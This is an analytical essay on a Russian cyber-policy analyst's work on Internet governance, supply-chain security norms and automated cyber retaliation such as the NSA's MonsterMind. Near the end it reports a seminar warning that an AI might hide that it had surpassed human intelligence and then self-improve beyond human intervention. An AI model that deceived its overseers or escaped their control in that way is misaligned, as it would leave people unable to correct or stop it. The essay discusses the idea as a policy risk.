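The Russian government wanted states to make the final decisions, with the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) overseeing the Internet's critical functions. At the ITU's Dubai conference in December 2012, Russia proposed a treaty provision stating that all states had equal rights to manage Internet addresses and domain names, but withdrew it for lack of support. The conference produced a milder treaty that does not contain the word "Internet". Even so, 55 countries refused to sign it, while 89 signed.

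Demidov agreed with Moscow's complaint about American control but did not support its remedy. He wanted governments to carry more weight inside ICANN, and supported a rule that its board could overrule the governments' advisory committee only by a two-thirds vote; ICANN settled on 60 per cent in 2016. He suggested a modest role for the ITU, which would recognise the engineers' existing standards so that governments would take them more seriously. He considered a split into national networks the greatest danger. In April 2015 a senior Russian official had said openly that Russia might build separate infrastructure with China if the United States did not give way.

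The 2016 handover ended the NTIA's role in every change to the root zone file, which had been the strongest argument for the Russian position. Russia did not change its view, and in January 2025 it and several of its neighbours again asked for state leadership and a binding treaty. CircleID criticised their submission as an opening for censorship. American control was evidently not Russia's only concern, since it wanted governments in charge regardless of who maintained the file.

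### Thousands of suppliers

The root zone has a single, well-known maintainer, but ordinary buyers of technology depend on many suppliers they may not know. IBM had 13,000 direct suppliers in more than 100 countries in 2017, and those suppliers had suppliers of their own. According to American figures from 2016, 72 per cent of companies in the United States lacked a full view of their supply chain. An intruder who gets into one supplier can reach all its customers. NotPetya, for example, spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software.

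Demidov and Persi Paoli took up this problem in their 2020 UNIDIR study, working mainly from published standards, laws, company policies and threat reports. They collected the international initiatives that mention supply chains or hidden functions in products, and sorted them by who led them, what they asked for and which risks they covered. They then compared the results with what companies already do. Their separate technical compendium has eight annexes, with definitions, attack cases and summaries of the initiatives.

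Staff from Huawei and Siemens commented on the study, which describes Huawei's security practices at length and recommends Siemens's supplier requirements as a good example. The authors thank both openly, but the passages about their companies still need more caution than the rest.

They found five kinds of response to the risk:

- Technical standards, which can take the International Organization for Standardization two to five years to produce.
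- National laws and regulations, including government purchasing rules.
- Companies' own checks on their suppliers.
- Guides, training and self-assessment tools.
- Norms, which arrived last and are the least developed.

In 2013 the UN's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) was the only body with a norm on the subject. The paper counts eight initiatives by 2019. Three came from groups of states: the GGE, the G7 and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. The paper classes the other five as multistakeholder: Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, Siemens's Charter of Trust, the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace and the French government's Paris Call.

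The increase is real, but the number overstates it. The G7 had mainly endorsed the GGE's norms, and Microsoft was behind two of the five multistakeholder efforts, one of which was only its own proposal to governments. Only the Charter of Trust is binding, and it applies to suppliers.

### Why a promise not to cheat is weak

"Positive" norms call for states or companies to do something, such as certify their products, while "negative" norms call for them to refrain from something, such as tampering with equipment before delivery. In their text, Demidov and Persi Paoli count five positive initiatives, two negative and one mixed, but their table marks two as purely positive, three as purely negative and three as both. By the table's count, six of the eight contain a prohibition.

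The authors thought negative norms weak because nobody has much incentive to obey them and nobody can reliably check compliance. A ban on hidden backdoors, meaning secret ways into a product, is an example. Suppose an engineer in one country finds an undocumented password in a router made in another, and the manufacturer says that a programmer left it there after testing. To show that anyone broke the ban, the buyer's government must prove that somebody planted the password on purpose. If it wants to accuse a state, it must also prove that the state was responsible, which is the attribution problem again. Even if the government proves all this, the norm carries no penalty. The ban also doesn't cover ordinary programming errors, and the same router may have one that is just as dangerous.

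A positive norm could require the manufacturer to let independent testers examine its code and updates, label components so that buyers can trace them, and repair flaws by a deadline. The buyer would not have to prove intent. If the manufacturer refused the testers or missed the deadline, customers could see that and buy elsewhere. Demidov and Persi Paoli therefore recommended combining positive norms with bans, so that the positive duties provide the practical mechanisms that a ban lacks.

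This advice is sound, but inspection has limits. In December 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had inserted malicious code into updates from the American software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers had received them. The intruders added the code while the company's systems were assembling the updates, so a tester who read only the stored source code would not have found it.

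Inspection also cannot show what a government might order a supplier to do in the future. After American and British officials raised fears of spying, the Russian company Kaspersky opened centres in Zurich and Madrid where governments could review its code, updates and detection rules. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department still banned sales of Kaspersky's software, largely because the Russian government had power over the company. Demidov had objected to Verisign for much the same reason. He worried that a foreign government could compel it to abuse its position, though he had no evidence that it had done so.

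### Gaps, recommendations and the UN's answer

The study lists eight gaps, including the weakness of bans. According to the study, several frameworks were also competing to become the global standard, and each government was inventing its own procedure for vetting foreign vendors. Small suppliers could hardly afford to comply with all of them. UN negotiators had little contact with the engineers who deal with supply chains, and most of the advanced national rules existed in a handful of countries.

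Their seven recommendations included common minimum requirements for suppliers, more uniform national vetting, help for countries with few specialists, and a standing platform through which industry could advise UN negotiators. They also wanted confidence-building measures, such as a shared system of digital identifiers for tracing components, and cited the 2013 Russian–American agreements that Demidov had praised in Moscow.

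More uniform vetting would help most where governments reject suppliers for technical reasons. It would do less for Kaspersky, whose problem was its nationality.

The norm they hoped to make practical came from the GGE's 2015 report. Under it, states should "take reasonable steps to ensure the integrity of the supply chain", as quoted by the United Nations (2020), and try to prevent the use of harmful hidden functions. The norm did not define reasonable steps. The GGE's final report, in 2021, gave examples: setting up impartial national frameworks for managing supply chain risk, requiring vendors to design products with security in mind, working towards compatible international standards, and prohibiting harmful hidden functions.

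This is close to the mixture of duties and bans that Demidov and Persi Paoli had recommended. UNIDIR was supporting the group at the time, but governments could well have reached the same result without the study. In 2024 the Open-ended Working Group added a voluntary checklist of practical steps for carrying out the norms, including this one. There is still no UN body that can inspect a supplier or rule on a government's complaint about a backdoor in imported equipment.

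## Automated retaliation and artificial intelligence

Demidov's main statement on machines that act without human involvement is a commentary on MonsterMind, a secret programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) known only from Edward Snowden's account. In an interview published by the magazine *Wired* in August 2014, Snowden said the programme would detect the start of a cyberattack on the United States, block it and strike back without human approval. Demidov wrote the commentary soon afterwards for *Security Index* with Elena Chernenko, a journalist at the newspaper *Kommersant*. They signed it jointly, so it is impossible to tell which passages are his.

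### The case against MonsterMind

Snowden objected mainly on privacy grounds. To find attacks, the software would have to intercept and inspect all traffic, and he thought this violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. Demidov and Chernenko were more worried about the effects abroad. They accepted automatic blocking, which had existed for years, but objected to the counterstrike because attackers often work through computers in third countries, and software that hits back at the apparent source may hit a bystander. Snowden had described a similar case, in which someone in China makes an attack appear to come from Russia and the software hits a Russian hospital in response.

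To illustrate this, they cited two American cases. In 2006 malware wiped the servers of a Chicago hospital that kept all its patient records electronically, and in 2009 an attack disabled the air conditioning at a Dallas hospital in 40-degree heat. The Dallas attacker appears to have been the hospital's own night guard, so that case shows how fragile hospitals are but is weak evidence about attacks across borders.

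States normally guard against such mistakes by talking to each other. The Russian–American hotlines still worked in the summer of 2014, but the working group where the two sides could have discussed MonsterMind had met only once before the freeze. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which includes both countries, had adopted 11 confidence-building measures in December 2013, all of them voluntary. In any case, Demidov and Chernenko wrote, a hotline can stop an escalation only if a human decides whether to retaliate.

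### A dam in America, a server in Omsk

In their example, Islamic State fighters in the Middle East disable a dam in the United States, and the traces lead to a server in Omsk, in Siberia. They do not spell out the implication, which is presumably that an automated system could retaliate against Russia for the fighters' attack.

If people are in charge, it could go like this:

1. American investigators trace the attack to Omsk.
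2. Officials in Washington use the hotline to ask Moscow about the server.
3. Russian specialists examine it and find that somebody abroad has been controlling it.
4. They disconnect it and pass on what they found, and the Americans look for the real attacker.

MonsterMind attacks the Omsk server within seconds of the first step. If a hosting company owns the server and also keeps a local clinic's records on it, the clinic loses those records. The Russian government then sees an American attack on a Russian clinic, while the US government sees a Russian attack on an American dam. The two governments first speak by phone after both countries have been hit.

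Demidov and Chernenko wrote that under the 2013 agreements the Americans would have to call before deciding on a response. That probably overstates it, since the agreements mainly opened communication channels. A call would help only if the Americans believed the answer, and Russia would deny involvement whether or not it was guilty. If attribution is as hard as Demidov and Chernenko thought, Russia would also have trouble proving who had hit the clinic. The scenario is still dangerous, because governments in a crisis act on suspicion, but it would take several mistakes in a row for the dam incident to lead to war.

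Specialists disagree about how likely a cyber incident is to escalate to armed conflict. According to Russia Matters, a Russian author writing with American colleagues thought it could happen, for instance if one side broke into the other's weapons systems. The Americans hesitated to agree because there had been no significant real examples.

### Why they did not trust deterrence

Demidov and Chernenko thought the argument that MonsterMind would deter attackers through certain, instant retaliation borrowed too much from nuclear strategy, which assumes that states can control how a conflict escalates. Stuxnet was aimed at one narrow target but, by their account, spread to many hundreds of devices around the world. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected machines, which strengthens their case. Retaliation also requires knowing whom to target. When researchers exposed Red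 October, a spying campaign that had reached dozens of countries, its operators ordered the malware to delete itself and disappeared.

Demidov and Chernenko contrasted cyber tools with nuclear weapons, which deter partly because nobody uses them. States use cyber tools every day because the tools are cheap and reusable, and their users seldom face consequences. Demidov and Chernenko saw MonsterMind as part of this trend, along with similar work in Britain, Israel, France, China and Russia. They added that a military theorist may see a difference between "proactive defence" and attack, but the difference is far from obvious to the engineer who has to program the defence, because defending a network well can involve scanning other people's networks for weaknesses.

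They concluded that it was too late to ban cyber weapons but that states could still try to prevent their automated use. But the following year, Demidov again treated a general ban on the military use of ICTs as a long-term goal. A ban on automated use alone might be even harder to verify, because a single setting could determine whether a program waits for an officer's approval, and foreign inspectors are unlikely to see it.

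Their practical advice was better supported. If the Pentagon did build an automated system, people would have to check and correct its work, using outside information as well as the system's own. They drew this lesson from the Cold War, when people caught false alarms from missile warning systems at the last moment. In September 1983 the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a reported American launch was an error. Such errors helped persuade Moscow and Washington to set up the nuclear risk reduction centres that the 2013 agreements later reused.

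### An unconfirmed programme and the need for speed

The US government has never confirmed what MonsterMind did, but Demidov and Chernenko wrote about the day it would enter service as if its function were settled. Demidov described it differently in a table in his 2015 report. He wrote that the NSA was both developing and using the software, and his example of what it did without human involvement was breaking into the servers behind an attack to get their data. That is still an intrusion into someone else's computer, possibly in a neutral country, but copying files from a server is much less serious than disabling a hospital. The case against MonsterMind in particular depends a great deal on which description is correct.

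The general argument still holds, because it applies to any system that retaliates without human approval. Others seemed to want such a system. Demidov and Chernenko mentioned a £2 million British Defence Ministry tender for something that sounded similar.

Speed is a better reason to build such systems. In 2003 the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable computers on the Internet in about ten minutes, too fast for a committee to meet and decide on a response. Automated defence has since become common. A UNIDIR glossary (2024) defines an AI agent as a system that performs tasks autonomously, and its examples include preventing and responding to cyber threats.

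But "responding" covers very different things. Software that cuts an infected machine off from the network has to be fast, and its mistakes harm the defender. Punishing the attacker can wait. The hard case lies between these two, when the only way to stop an attack in progress is to disable a server abroad. Demidov and Chernenko did not discuss this case. Their logic suggests asking the country that hosts the server to switch it off, which works if somebody there answers quickly and is willing to help.

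Maxim Simonenko, a young researcher whose comment the journal printed beside the article, expected militaries to learn by trial and error in combat, which would push them to build better tools for identifying attackers. He may be right, but the errors would harm bystanders.

### From human checks to a ban

A few years later Demidov made a stronger demand with Chernenko and Lukyanov. In *Increasing International Cooperation in Cybersecurity and Adapting Cyber Norms*, they wrote that cyber weapons operating without human involvement "should be outlawed", and named MonsterMind as an example. They wanted the restriction within five years. This time they stressed the risk to the information of people in innocent third countries and did not mention accidental war. The American Council on Foreign Relations published the paper, which is undated but mentions a meeting of November 2017.

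They proposed working through the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which are weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Those talks have their own Group of Governmental Experts, separate from the GGE on ICTs. The venue was an awkward choice because the talks have mostly dealt with physical weapons such as drones, and a program that wipes a server may not count as lethal.

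Chernenko and colleagues also suggested an international cyber court. A state would present its evidence, the accused state would answer, and independent experts would test the claims. The court could perhaps determine who attacked the dam, but only after months of work, so it would be of little use if software had already retaliated.

On 21 December 2017 Demidov spoke on a panel in Moscow with Motohiro Tsuchiya of Keio University in Japan, and Chernenko moderated. The Carnegie Endowment's announcement, *Global Cybersecurity Norms in an Age of Great Power Rivalry* (2017), lists questions about whether states could agree on limits for offensive cyber capabilities, what the prospects were for a cyber court, and whether a constructive discussion on regulating non-military technologies worldwide, "including AI", was possible amid rivalry between great powers and competition between companies.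 The page gives no answers, so it shows that Demidov took part in a discussion of AI regulation but not what he thought of it.

### What Demidov wrote about AI itself

Demidov's most direct statement on AI predates all of this. It appears in "From Access Rights to Network Intelligence", an essay he published with the Russian International Affairs Council in March 2013 about how the Internet might change over the next 40 years. Most of the essay is about connected devices. He imagined factories that adjust their output by exchanging data with each other, which he called "global automated capitalism", and people who control machines by thought, even to launch a drone attack in Afghanistan.

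Near the end he predicted a technological singularity, the point at which progress becomes too fast for people to monitor or control. He described progress as a hyperbola, where its speed at time *t* is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*) and so becomes infinite at a definite date *T*, which never happens with exponential growth. He gave no date or measurements. He wrote that "full-fledged artificial intelligence" would then produce knowledge without human involvement, absorb everything on the Internet and grow almost instantly, with "unpredictable effects". For the growth, he cited a book on longevity by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman.

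This is a summary of someone else's idea and includes no policy proposal. It also fits badly with his closing remark that the Internet, like any technology, is amoral and that its effects depend on how people use it. If an AI were beyond human control, its effects would no longer depend only on its users' intentions.

Demidov did not develop the idea in his later reports. The opening chapter of the 2015 report reviews cloud computing, the Internet of Things, augmented reality, 3D printing and cryptocurrencies as major technology trends, but does not include AI among them. In 2020 Demidov and Persi Paoli mentioned in passing that companies use AI to run their supply chains, for example to predict problems and support decisions. They added that such digital tools make firms more efficient but also bring new cybersecurity risks.

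### Comparison with the debate of 2025–2026

There is no known comment by Demidov on the AI debates of 2025 and 2026, so what follows is inference from the MonsterMind texts.

UNIDIR, where Demidov used to work, now works on the kind of remedy he favoured. Digital Watch's *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* lists UNIDIR studies on confidence-building measures for AI and on the link between AI and ICT security, and an online portal where governments can publish their AI policies. *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023) covers both the risks and the possible measures. *Securing Cyberspace for Peace* (Mraz, 2026) reviews the cyber threats of 2025, and its director's foreword says AI spread rapidly that year. Persi Paoli advised on the first and contributed to the second, but neither is evidence of Demidov's views.

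Outside UNIDIR, Miotto reasons similarly in *Венский документ 2011 года и использование искусственного интеллекта в военном деле* ("The Vienna Document 2011 and the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Affairs"), listing misperception and unintended escalation among the main risks of military AI. The Vienna Document is an OSCE agreement under which states tell each other about their forces and exercises. For automated cyber defence, the same approach might mean that states give notice of tests or say which kinds of response always need a person's approval. Demidov would probably have liked that, since he and Chernenko wanted technical exchanges to come before legal guarantees.

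Smaller countries may find such rules harder to follow. France and the Paris Peace Forum held a round table on AI in cyberspace during the first substantive session of the UN's Global Mechanism on ICTs. According to the event's United Nations listing, states have to understand a fast-moving threat while relying on the same AI models for their own defence. A government that buys its automated defence system from abroad may not know how that system will respond.

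The PIR Center's recent discussions are closer to the 2013 essay than to the MonsterMind commentary. At a seminar reported in PIR Center's *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of International Security* (2025), Yulia Tseshkovskaya of the centre's advisory board warned that an AI might hide that it had surpassed human intelligence and then improve itself too quickly for anyone to intervene. Demidov's essay also described runaway growth, but not deception. Tseshkovskaya named people's ability to oversee a system and intervene as one of the three pillars of AI safety, which is roughly what Demidov and Chernenko had asked of MonsterMind. Yet she expected states that build AI into their defence to gain a significant advantage, and that gives them a reason to limit human intervention.

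Vadim Kozyulin, another PIR Center expert, called AI "merely a tool" and held that only people are responsible for killings carried out with it, according to PIR Center's *Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On that view, someone would have to answer for the strike on the clinic in Omsk even though nobody chose to attack it. Kozyulin's view addresses who is to blame for the strike, while Demidov and Chernenko were trying to prevent it.

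The United States and China have affirmed in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi did so in Lima in November 2024, according to the White House's account of their meeting. The commitment does not cover cyber operations, so it would not stop a program from striking the server in Omsk. Extending it to cyber operations would also require deciding what counts as control, because an officer who approves a target five seconds after it appears on the screen is formally in control but has had no time to call Moscow.
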